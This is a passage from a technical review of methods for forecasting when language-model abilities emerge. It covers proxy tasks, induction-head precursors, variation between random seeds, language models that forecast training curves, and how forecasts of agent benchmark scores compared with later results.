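Only the breakthrough pattern matches what other researchers call emergence. The inverse and nonmonotonic patterns may be harder to forecast, because small models show a clear trend in the wrong direction.

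The 28 tasks are not necessarily unpredictable in principle, because some irregular patterns come from how an ability is tested rather than from the ability itself. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from the models that Magnusson and colleagues trained on 25 data recipes. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first set of models and smooth in the second. BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) had a visible trend in the first set and none in the second, because the second set covered too narrow a range of losses. The two sets also differed in architecture, prompts and, on CommonsenseQA, the number of answer options.

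The text used to measure loss can also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two corpora, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Snell and colleagues used C4 loss to conclude that OpenLLaMA V2 had the better data, so that comparison may be worth repeating with other text.

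Clustering-On-Difficulty avoids some of these problems by training all models on the same data, having them answer each question many times, and discarding groups without a clear trend. But a developer has to find out which tasks have scores that follow a predictable trend, and Lourie and colleagues offer no way to tell in advance. They recommend plotting the scores for each new setup before trusting any formula.

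Another way to avoid choosing a formula is to train a forecaster. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a language model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for formulas based on a logistic curve. It is trained on public checkpoints and works on model families it has not seen, but it is unclear how well it predicts scores on tasks where the early scores are all at chance.

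### Onset within a training run

Researchers have forecast the timing of emergence most accurately for induction, a very simple ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when induction would appear in small models from the formation of an internal component that looks at the previous token. Across 30 models with identical settings, the time when this component formed had a Spearman correlation of 0.977 with the time when induction appeared. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run.

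Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without changing it, to two new setups. Its intervals contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs in one setup and 9 of 10 in the other. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself, the previous-token component formed in all ten runs that could not develop induction. Relying on that component alone therefore gave ten false alarms, while a rule that combined it with other evidence gave none.

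*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a similar test on public models. After fitting one constant to five models, the researchers forecast when induction would appear in six others. All six forecasts were within 25% of the true time, and the median error was 5%.

Model size may not affect when induction appears. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fitted a regression to 35 models and found that induction appeared earlier in training with larger batches and longer contexts, while the number of parameters had no effect. However, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that larger models learned another simple repetition task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between random seeds.

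### Language models as forecasters of training runs

Experienced researchers often judge a training run from its settings and the start of its loss curve. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same. They collected 682 real runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the rest of the curve.

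Zhao and colleagues compared 11 language models with methods that fit curves or learn from past runs. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public, with sparse logs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

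The language models had only a small advantage over curve fitting on smooth loss curves, because the first part of the curve already gives most of the information needed to predict the rest. They did much better than curve fitting on noisy rewards, where about a third of the best model's lead came from reading the description and code. Adding the full curves of three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39% on loss curves. Letting the models run code and search the literature cost up to 18 times as much but improved the forecasts little.

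Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models can choose the better training recipe when the recipes differ in a change that has not happened yet. They trained 72 small models and, for half of them, stopped updating the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) partway through, after the observed part of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs, while picking the current leader was right in 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol also forecast that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured rise was 0.116. All 36 pairs test the same change, so the result is weak evidence of how often the models would judge other changes correctly.

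Zhang and colleagues' early forecasts could not distinguish two learning-rate schedules before they diverged. Forecasting with a language model addresses this weakness because the model can take the planned schedule as input. On pairs of runs that differed only in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time, compared with 45% for picking whichever run was currently ahead.

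None of the forecasters gave good warning of runs that later failed. When a failure was 2% of the training budget away, the best language models rated the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about 73% of the time, and they did worse when the failure was further away. With false alarms allowed on one in five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of failures. A failing run and an emergent ability are different events, but both break from the earlier curve, and the forecasters were weakest at predicting such breaks.

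Zhao and colleagues did not ask the models to forecast when an ability would appear. In principle, combining a forecast of the loss with a known threshold would give that prediction. On pretraining runs from Marin, an open training project, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of the loss had an average error of 0.108, even when it was given closely related runs. A similar error for a LLaMA 2 model near its threshold would correspond to a factor of almost three in model size.

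## Why a proxy might come before the ability

Most of the forecasts described so far rest on patterns in past scores, and those patterns can break when a developer trains a new model. The usual argument for trusting proxy tasks is that a complex ability depends on simpler skills that a model learns first. To call a weather service, for example, a model has to understand the request, pick a tool from a list, find the name of the city and write the call in the right format. The call fails if any step is wrong, so scores on the steps can rise long before the score on the whole call does.

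This argument does not show that reading comprehension or idioms are among the skills that tool use needs, or that a model with all the skills will combine them.

### How skills combine in theory

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, model mathematically how skills combine. They picture language as a huge collection of short texts. Understanding each text takes several skills, drawn at random from a large set. For example, a sentence might require working out who "they" are, knowing what a city council does and following the word "because". A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on simple multiple-choice questions about texts that need that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that need both.

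The theory links competence to loss. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's mistakes on the questions closely track the remainder, which they call excess loss. They use a published scaling law:

L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss. The formula gives a loss of 1.86 for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.73 for ten times more of both. The total loss falls by only 7%, but the excess over 1.61 falls by about half. The main result follows in four steps, shown here with invented error rates.

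1. A model makes mistakes on 10% of the texts. Each text draws on random skills, so the mistakes can't pile up on a large share of the skills, and the model is reasonably competent on most single skills.
2. A model at ten times the scale has half the excess loss and makes mistakes on 5% of the texts.
3. Join the texts at random in pairs. About 10% of the joined texts now contain a mistake, the same share as in step 1.
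4. Each joined text draws on random pairs of skills, so the reasoning in step 1 applies to pairs. The larger model is at least as competent on most pairs as the smaller one was on most single skills.

Another tenfold increase extends the result to groups of four skills, and a thousandfold increase over the first model extends it to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² groups of eight, far more than any corpus could contain, so the model must combine skills in ways it never saw in training. If the theory holds, competence on single skills is an early sign of competence on pairs at about ten times the scale.

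The theory gives only limited support for proxy tasks. Its guarantees cover only texts like those in the training data, and some skills and combinations of skills may never form. Arora and Goyal also expect competence to rise gradually, so the theory does not explain sudden jumps. Most importantly, the theory derives everything from the loss, so two models with the same excess loss and the same kind of text get the same guarantee, and a proxy score would add nothing. Proxies are useful when skills improve at different rates in different models, but Arora and Goyal say their theory cannot predict these rates.

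### The order of skills in real models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) directly tests whether models learn simple skills before tasks that combine them. It uses 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chain them, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers ran all the tasks on checkpoints saved during the first trillion tokens of training, using ten models from four families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a task as learned once accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

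In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 and before both in 3. If the order were random, a composite with two parts would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time, so the result is fairly good support for the idea that the parts appear first. However, the count treats ties as correct and places any task a model never learned at the end. Models usually scored zero throughout on composites that involve spelling a word backward, so many of these probably counted as correctly ordered only because the models never learned them.

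All three cases in which a composite task emerged before both of its parts involve naming a first letter. The example of the simple task uses a whole phrase, while the composites use a single word, so the simple task may just have been harder. Whether one task is part of another can depend on details of the test like these.

Models also learned the tasks in a similar order. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64, even between families trained on different data. Copying came first, then changes of case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. This is encouraging for a method that chooses proxies using other developers' models. The correlation fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues defined learning as reaching a set fraction of a model's own best score, since a weak model can reach half of a poor score very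 early.

They also predicted how accuracy on a held-out composite task would change during training. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before it answered, then estimated the held-out task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar activity. When the known tasks included other composites, the predictions were off by 11 percentage points on average. With only simple tasks, the average error was 24 points, although the predicted curves still had roughly the right shape. So a model's results on simple tasks alone did not show how well it would combine the skills involved.

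This was not a forecast either, because the method requires a model that already has the ability. The internal activity came only from questions the model answered correctly.

### The shared space behind the tool-use forecasts

Zhang and colleagues offer their own argument in the 2026 paper. They suppose that proxy tasks and tool use draw on a common set of underlying abilities, which they describe mathematically as a shared latent space. Let *x*ⱼ(*c*) be the score of training recipe *c* on proxy task *j* at an early checkpoint *t*₀, and *X*ⱼ(*c*) the score at the end of training, *T*. Let *y*(*c*) be the final tool-use score. The argument has three parts:

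Xⱼ(c) ≈ xⱼ(c) + βⱼ log(T / t₀)

y(c) ≈ Σⱼ wⱼ Xⱼ(c)

xⱼ(c) = αⱼ y(c) + noise

In the first line, proxy scores climb smoothly, with a slope βⱼ for each task. In the second, a weighted sum of proxies approximates tool use. In the third, each early proxy score is a linear function of final tool use plus random noise, with less noise for tasks with high robustness scores.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
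|---|---|
| Proxy scores follow a smooth curve | Earlier work on other tasks; the new results allow a partial check |
| Proxies and tool use share underlying abilities | An assumption, consistent with correlations across finished models |
| Early proxy scores are linear in final tool use | An assumption |
| The chosen weights rank recipes correctly | Tests on six recipes at two sizes |
| Repeated runs give the same result | An assumption; one run per recipe |
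| Data and settings stay fixed after the checkpoint | An assumption, which the paper's own change of learning-rate schedule breaks |

The published totals allow a rough check of the first step. For the runs that kept the original schedule, extending a curve through each data recipe's weighted proxy scores at 0.5 and 2.4 trillion tokens gives totals at 3.6 trillion within 0.7 points of the measured ones. But the slopes differ between recipes, whereas the formula has a single slope per task. At 1.8 billion parameters, the recipe with balanced sources improves about 1.7 times as fast as the low-perplexity one. All six totals at that size also fall slightly between 3.2 and 3.6 trillion tokens, although the formula predicts a rise.

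The second step is almost meaningless unless someone fixes the weights in advance. With six recipes and six proxy tasks, some set of weights will nearly always reproduce the tool-use scores exactly, even if the proxies have nothing to do with tool use. Zhang and colleagues derived their weights from other data, and the evidence for the method is how well those weights ranked the recipes.

Those weights do not follow from the third step. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the best weight for a task is αⱼ divided by the variance of its noise. Of two tasks with the same α, the one with four times the noise variance should get a quarter of the weight, but the sigmoid weights can't differ that much because they all lie between one half and one. The results of the ranking tests are therefore only weak evidence for or against the theory.

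The three lines describe only a correlation between proxy skills and tool use, which would also hold if general model quality raised every score together. They don't establish that proxy skills must form before tool use, or that tool use needs them. Evidence of a real precursor has to come from an ability whose mechanism researchers understand.

### The component that forms before induction

Induction is the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", induction predicts "Curie". In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, attention heads let the model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. An early head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Curie" is marked as following "Marie". A later head, at the second "Marie", finds the token with that record and copies it.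 The later head has no record to find until the early head works, so the early head's step has to come before induction.

Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, varying only the random seed. All 30 gained induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The head that looks at the previous token formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and the models formed it in almost the same order as they gained induction.

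Training loss ranked the runs just as well. Even with the best threshold, chosen in hindsight, the loss gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, and in at least one run it crossed the threshold after induction had appeared. A rank correlation can be nearly perfect even when the signal only detects the ability as it appears. The same caution applies to the tool-use forecasts, whose most accurate rankings came at the end of pretraining. Small early improvements in copying had a correlation of −0.03 with the time of emergence, so a finer score on the target task would not have helped here.

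Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step interval for the forecast, and it contained the true time in all of the other 15. That interval is much narrower than the 1,750-step spread between the earliest and latest runs. The gap between the head forming and induction varies with the training settings, and halving either the learning rate or the batch size made it about 2.3 times as long. Over 80 runs with varied settings, the head formed at a median of 84% of the time to induction, so multiplying the time the head formed by 1.19 gives a better forecast than adding 975 steps.

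The previous-token head also formed before induction in public models. At 1 billion training tokens, an OLMo-2 model had the head but no induction. Public models usually have only one run per configuration, so they can confirm the order but can't show whether the head predicts differences between runs.

In the Pythia family of open models, induction appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training. Zhang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint was at 500 billion tokens, long after simple copying should have formed. The previous-token head shows that precursors can exist, but it would not help to forecast tool use. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

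### Runs that could not gain the ability

If every run eventually gains an ability, any signal that rises during training will look like a good warning. To measure false alarms, Howe trained models in which induction could not form and checked whether the signal rose anyway. Some trained on the same language without repeated passages, so copying did not help. Others had only one layer, too few for the mechanism described above.

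The previous-token head did not form in either group. Howe had expected it to form in the models without repetition, but each token in that language depended only on the one before it, so the models could learn this without looking further back. Howe then made a second language in which the next token depends on the last two tokens, so that the head is useful for ordinary prediction.

| Blocked runs | False alarms from the head alone | False alarms from the combined signal |
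|---|---|---|
| First language, no repetition | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| First language, one layer | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Second language | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the second language's blocked runs, the head formed between steps 650 and 4,400. Copying alone also gave false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined signal requires both the head and some early copying to be present at the same check. In the ten second-language runs that gained induction, it correctly ranked when each run would do so, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

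Howe calls the false-alarm rate certified, which is too strong. With no false alarms in 10 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% limit. Over all 33 blocked runs in the study, the limit is about 9%.

The second language shows how a proxy task can mislead. Models learn reading comprehension because it helps them predict ordinary text, whether or not they will use tools, just as these models learned to look at the previous token. A rising proxy score shows that a model has one ingredient of the ability, but not that it will gain the others. Zhang and colleagues had no blocked runs, because every recipe produced some tool use after fine-tuning. So nobody knows how often their proxies would give a false alarm. A developer could build blocked runs by removing everything that resembles a function call from the training data and skipping the fine-tuning on calls.

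### Same settings, different abilities

All of Howe's unblocked runs gained induction, but runs that differ only in random seed do not always gain the same abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports tests on Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. For each run, the researchers looked for the first checkpoint that correctly completed a given prompt, such as a repeated string of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to complete the string. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten did, but at widely different points in training.

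They also looked for what changed when the ability appeared. They took the checkpoint just before and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after. This recovered most of the gain, so the rest of what the model needed was already in place. That agrees with the idea that parts form first, but checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, so the result shows only that the other parts were ready shortly before the ability appeared. They chose the heads with the largest effect and studied one prompt at a time, and the ability appeared at different times for different prompts.

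Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of chance at a larger scale in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size. A developer who trains one model per size is likely to see the jump and miss the gradual rise.

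The split also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues retrained 80 partly re-initialized copies of it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU in the mixture, most copies gave no valid answers and scored near zero. With 10%, the copies formed two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. The two groups at 10% were also visible in the loss on MMLU answers, but not in the pretraining loss, whose distribution across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak.

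A grammar experiment shows why a proxy might miss such a split. Models learned to turn statements into questions from ordinary examples that fit both the correct English rule and a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb. A test made of such examples can't show which rule a model learned. On sentences where the rules disagree, most of the larger models scored 100% and some scored 0%. A proxy that both groups pass equally well would also miss this difference.

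Averages over many questions are much steadier than results on individual questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained 45 new Pythia models to add to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss. But on individual questions, models that differed only in seed agreed moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

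Both findings can be true because random gains and losses on individual questions largely cancel out in an average. Van der Wal and colleagues could not test this on hard tasks because all their models scored at chance on four of the eight benchmarks. T-Eval scores many separate parts of tool use, so it may behave more like an average than like a single ability. But if success on T-Eval depends on one hard step, such as producing a valid tool call, its scores could split as MMLU's did.

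### Forecasting a probability

When runs fall into two groups, a single predicted score can be one that almost no run gets. For example, if half of the runs score 90% and the other half score 0%, the average is 45%. A useful forecast gives the probability that a run will succeed and the score to expect if it does. The table shows invented probabilities of success for five model sizes, where a successful run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%. Each of the last two columns shows the results of a developer who trained one model per size.

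| Model size | Probability of success | Average over many runs | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 billion | 20% | 18% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 billion | 50% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 billion | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% |
| 16 billion | 95% | 85.5% | 90% | 90% |

Developer A would conclude that the ability appears at 8 billion parameters, and Developer B might suspect a faulty test. With these probabilities, running each size once gives either one switch from failure to success or no switch about 73% of the time. In the other 27%, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. The size at which the ability seems to emerge depends partly on chance.

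A few repeated runs can also fail to reveal the split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. If 80% of runs succeed, three runs will all succeed or all fail about half the time, and the variance between them will look tiny. Zhang and colleagues used three runs to estimate chance variation for the robustness score. If 20% of runs succeed, five runs will all fail a third of the time. A safety team that finds no dangerous ability in one trained model has therefore learned little about whether a second training run with the same settings might produce it.

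Before a run starts, a forecaster can only estimate the probability that the ability will emerge for that recipe and size. During training, an internal precursor can refine the estimate for that particular run, as the previous-token head did for the time at which induction appeared. Proxy scores from the same run could do this for tool use, but only if the chance differences between runs that decide the outcome also affect the proxies. In the grammar experiment, those differences did not affect scores on the ordinary examples.

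Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that the share of successful runs is a better quantity to extrapolate. In the addition task, this share rose fairly smoothly with model size while the curves for individual seeds jumped, so a developer could estimate it at several small sizes and extend the trend. This method can't predict the size at which successful runs first appear. No model below a minimum size learned to handle longer numbers, so even 200 runs there give a success rate of zero and no trend to extend. Successful runs appeared abruptly when the models grew from two layers to three.

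## Whether forecasts carry over to new recipes, later models and agents

Zhang and colleagues took their relevance scores from finished chat models and their robustness scores from models with 1.8 billion parameters. The weights computed from these scores are not guaranteed to work for a developer's new run, which may be larger, use different data and include much more training after pretraining.

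### Small runs as evidence about large ones

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat a change to a training recipe like a treatment in a medical trial. The effect of the change is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ψ is the recipe, *a* is the change, *y* is the outcome and ∅ means no change. A small experiment measures the effect for a scaled-down recipe ψ′. The result has external validity if τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′), meaning that the change does the same thing at full scale. Replacing the outcome *y* with a cheaper one, *y*′, requires τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ), which they call construct validity.

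A proxy-task forecast needs both equalities because it uses other tasks in place of tool use and an early checkpoint in place of the finished model. To choose between two recipes, a developer needs only the two effects to have the same sign. Even this weaker condition fails in the tool-use tests, where balanced data sources gave the best model at 1.8 billion parameters but not at 7 billion.

König and colleagues argue that no number of experiments on small models can establish external validity, and that researchers have to train larger models and compare. A scaling law is a claim that results carry over, and some of these claims have held up well. DeepSeek, for example, predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But several groups have found that scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only while the mixture of pretraining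 data stays the same.

Forecasts carry over worst for emergent abilities, because a change that would make an ability emerge earlier has no measurable effect on models below the point of emergence.

A few large runs are also weaker confirmation than they seem. If a forecast correctly orders all three of three independent pairs of recipes in a large-scale check, the 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy is only 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The bound rises to 55% for five out of five and 74% for ten out of ten. Zhang and colleagues' forecast ordered 14 of 15 pairs correctly at 7 billion parameters, but the 15 pairs share six models, so they count for fewer than 15 independent checks.

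### Forecasting from public models' scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses other developers' models and published results instead of training new models. It collects scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the next such sum, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasizes math and code, and the third mainly programming. Within a family of models, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differ in how much they gain from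 the same compute.

To forecast a new task, Ruan and colleagues fit a curve from the three components to the task's score:

y = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

*S*₁ to *S*₃ are a model's component values, and the β weights and α come from models already tested on the task. The table uses a single component and the invented constants β = 10 and α = −12.

| Component value | Forecast score on the new task |
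|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% |
| 0.92 | 6% |
| 1.10 | 27% |
| 1.27 | 67% |

The component rises in even steps, but the score stays near zero and then climbs. An ability that looks emergent on a plot of five models can follow a smooth curve on a plot of 77.

Ruan and colleagues tested this on four BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. They fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the performance of the other 30. The predictions were much more accurate than ones based on compute or model size. On the two arithmetic tasks, however, so many of the 47 models were already near perfect that the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter to make the test harder. The method could often locate the rise in performance even when the fitted models scored only slightly above chance, but if every fitted model is at chance,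 the data don't determine β or α.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted the scores of agents, which are models that act over many steps, for instance by running commands and reading the results. On two collections of agent tasks, they held out the top 10% of models, including GPT-4, and predicted those models' scores well from models more than 10 points weaker. The held-out group contained only a handful of models.

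In their most convincing test, they took the fitted curves they had published in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, up to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions on the emergent tasks held. Four months is a short time, though. The method also needs the new model's benchmark scores, so it applies only after the model has been trained.

### Forecasts for agents at the start of 2026

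In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction by using release date and training compute, which people can know or guess in advance. They forecast the best score any model would reach at a given time.

The simplest version uses a curve to predict the benchmark score directly from date or compute. The others first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then a curve to convert that measure into a score. The measure is either Ruan and colleagues' first component or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. A model rated 100 Elo points above another should win about 64% of the time.

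The methods were tested on 38 models and six question-answering benchmarks. Each method was fitted to older models and then used to predict the scores of newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
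| First component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The first component did best, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their real forecasts because almost every leading model has a rating and many lack the benchmark scores. They based these forecasts on dates rather than compute, which companies rarely disclose. The table rests on few models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so it provides little evidence about errors a year ahead.

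The forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), Cybench (hacking challenges from professional competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where a score of 1 matches human experts). An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the forecasters' own simple scaffold scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best public one scored 62.2%. The forecasters therefore made separate forecasts for simple scaffolds and for the best ones.

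| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast for January 2026, best scaffold | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.13 |

The scores in the last column come from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The RE-Bench figure covers five of the seven tasks.

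Only the forecast of 87% was within the typical error of the earlier tests. The forecast for simple scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified missed by more. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a run that used the same plain scaffold for every model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% of the tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected good scaffolding to add 33 points, but the difference was about 4.

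The most likely reason is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost all the models used for the forecasts predate them, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that this change might make their forecasts too low. Their simple scaffold also did not use extra computation at answer time, while the model that scored 76.8% ran at a high reasoning setting, so the forecasts and that score are not fully comparable.

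Human forecasters had similar trouble. Epoch AI's review covers a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers. Their median forecast was very close on RE-Bench (1.1), too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%) and 20 points too low on Cybench (62%). Some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach a fixed level.

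| Milestone | Forecast | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 93.9% by April 2026 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | January 2028 | not given | 97% by September 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench, best scaffold | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 100% of the tasks tested, by a model from February 2026 |
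| Expert level on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Above it by the end of 2025 |

The 93.9% is Claude Mythos Preview's score on a leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Anthropic had not made that model generally available. The 97% is from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which used a small standard scaffold. For Cybench, *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in one of Anthropic's safety reports, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score on 35 of the 40 challenges. Its overall score was therefore at least 87.5%, and it probably passed the 90% mark.

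The forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was very accurate, and the other three were late by about a year or more. All four cover the same short period, so they are closer to one test of the method than to four independent tests.

Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI models under two scaffolds on a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 mini beat GPT-5.4 nano by 38.3% to 37.4% with a plain command line, but nano won by 52.1% to 50.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool. A proxy that gives each model a single score, regardless of scaffold, can't predict both rankings.

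### Weights learned on older models

A proxy's relation to its target can weaken as models improve. HumanEval carried heavy weight for the agent benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used. It separated their models very well, with scores from 12% for Llama-2-7B's chat version to 90% for GPT-4. But among the ten base models that Yu and colleagues studied in 2026, HumanEval had no positive correlation with SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is loose, because the agent tasks differ and one study tested chat models while the other tested base models. Still, a benchmark does little to distinguish good models once they all nearly solve it.

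Zhang and colleagues' relevance scores date from the same period as Ruan and colleagues' data and are based on models such as Llama 2 and Baichuan2. The weights ranked newly trained models well in 2026, but those models had 1.8 or 7 billion parameters and were still weak at tool use, so they were more like the models used to derive the weights than current models are. rBridge's weak results across model families also suggest that a score fitted in one setting needs refitting for another.

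The general measures also become outdated. Ruan and colleagues' first component stops rising once models reach the top of its benchmarks. Elo ratings have no ceiling, but they only measure a model relative to the others in the pool. A forecast that a model rated 1,400 will solve 60% of some benchmark therefore applies to today's ratings. After two years of new entrants, a model with that rating may be weaker.

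Target benchmarks also stop separating the best models as scores approach the maximum. The top three models on Vals AI's page score 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. On 500 problems, each score has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so we can't tell which of the three is best, and a proxy fitted to their ranking would be fitted to noise.

### Abilities built after pretraining

Developers now build much of a model's skill at math, coding and tool use with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model checks the results, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. A proxy score from a base model is measured before this training, so it might miss what matters most for the final model's abilities.

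The evidence so far is more favorable to base-model proxies than that argument suggests. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to early pretraining checkpoints and compares their pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries, before and after this training. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before generally had a higher one after. This makes sense if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens solutions that a model already finds occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 2% of tries has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries. At 0.1%, the chance is 3%, and the model has very few successes to learn from.

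Yu and colleagues built a test for base models that can't yet carry out a whole coding task. They recorded an agent's work on a task, replayed it up to a decisive step, and had the base model continue from there. The benchmark's own checker then scored the result. The best version of the test had a Spearman correlation of 0.964 with the finished models' SWE-bench Verified scores. With ten models, that is equivalent to two rankings that differ only in the order of three separate pairs of neighboring models.

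This is a strong result, but the ten models were easy to tell apart. The published scores for eight of them range from 38.8% to 80.6%, a much wider spread than a developer sees among six recipes at one size. In part of the study, the replayed tasks came from SWE-bench Verified itself, so the proxy and target shared a benchmark. Several developers also released more than one finished model from the same base, and a score from the base can't be used to distinguish between those models.

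A smaller study, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), scored three base models on how well they separate good answers from bad ones, then trained each with reinforcement learning on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The models' final ranking broadly matched their scores, and Qwen3-4B beat the larger Qwen2.5-7B as predicted. With only three models, a full match would happen by chance one time in six.

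*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) looks at individual problems. Separate reinforcement-learning runs from the same base model tend to fix the same problems, while a different base model improves on different ones. Checkpoints that have already had this training predict the gains better than signals measured before it. A developer partway through pretraining could therefore learn more from a short reinforcement-learning trial on the current checkpoint than from another benchmark.

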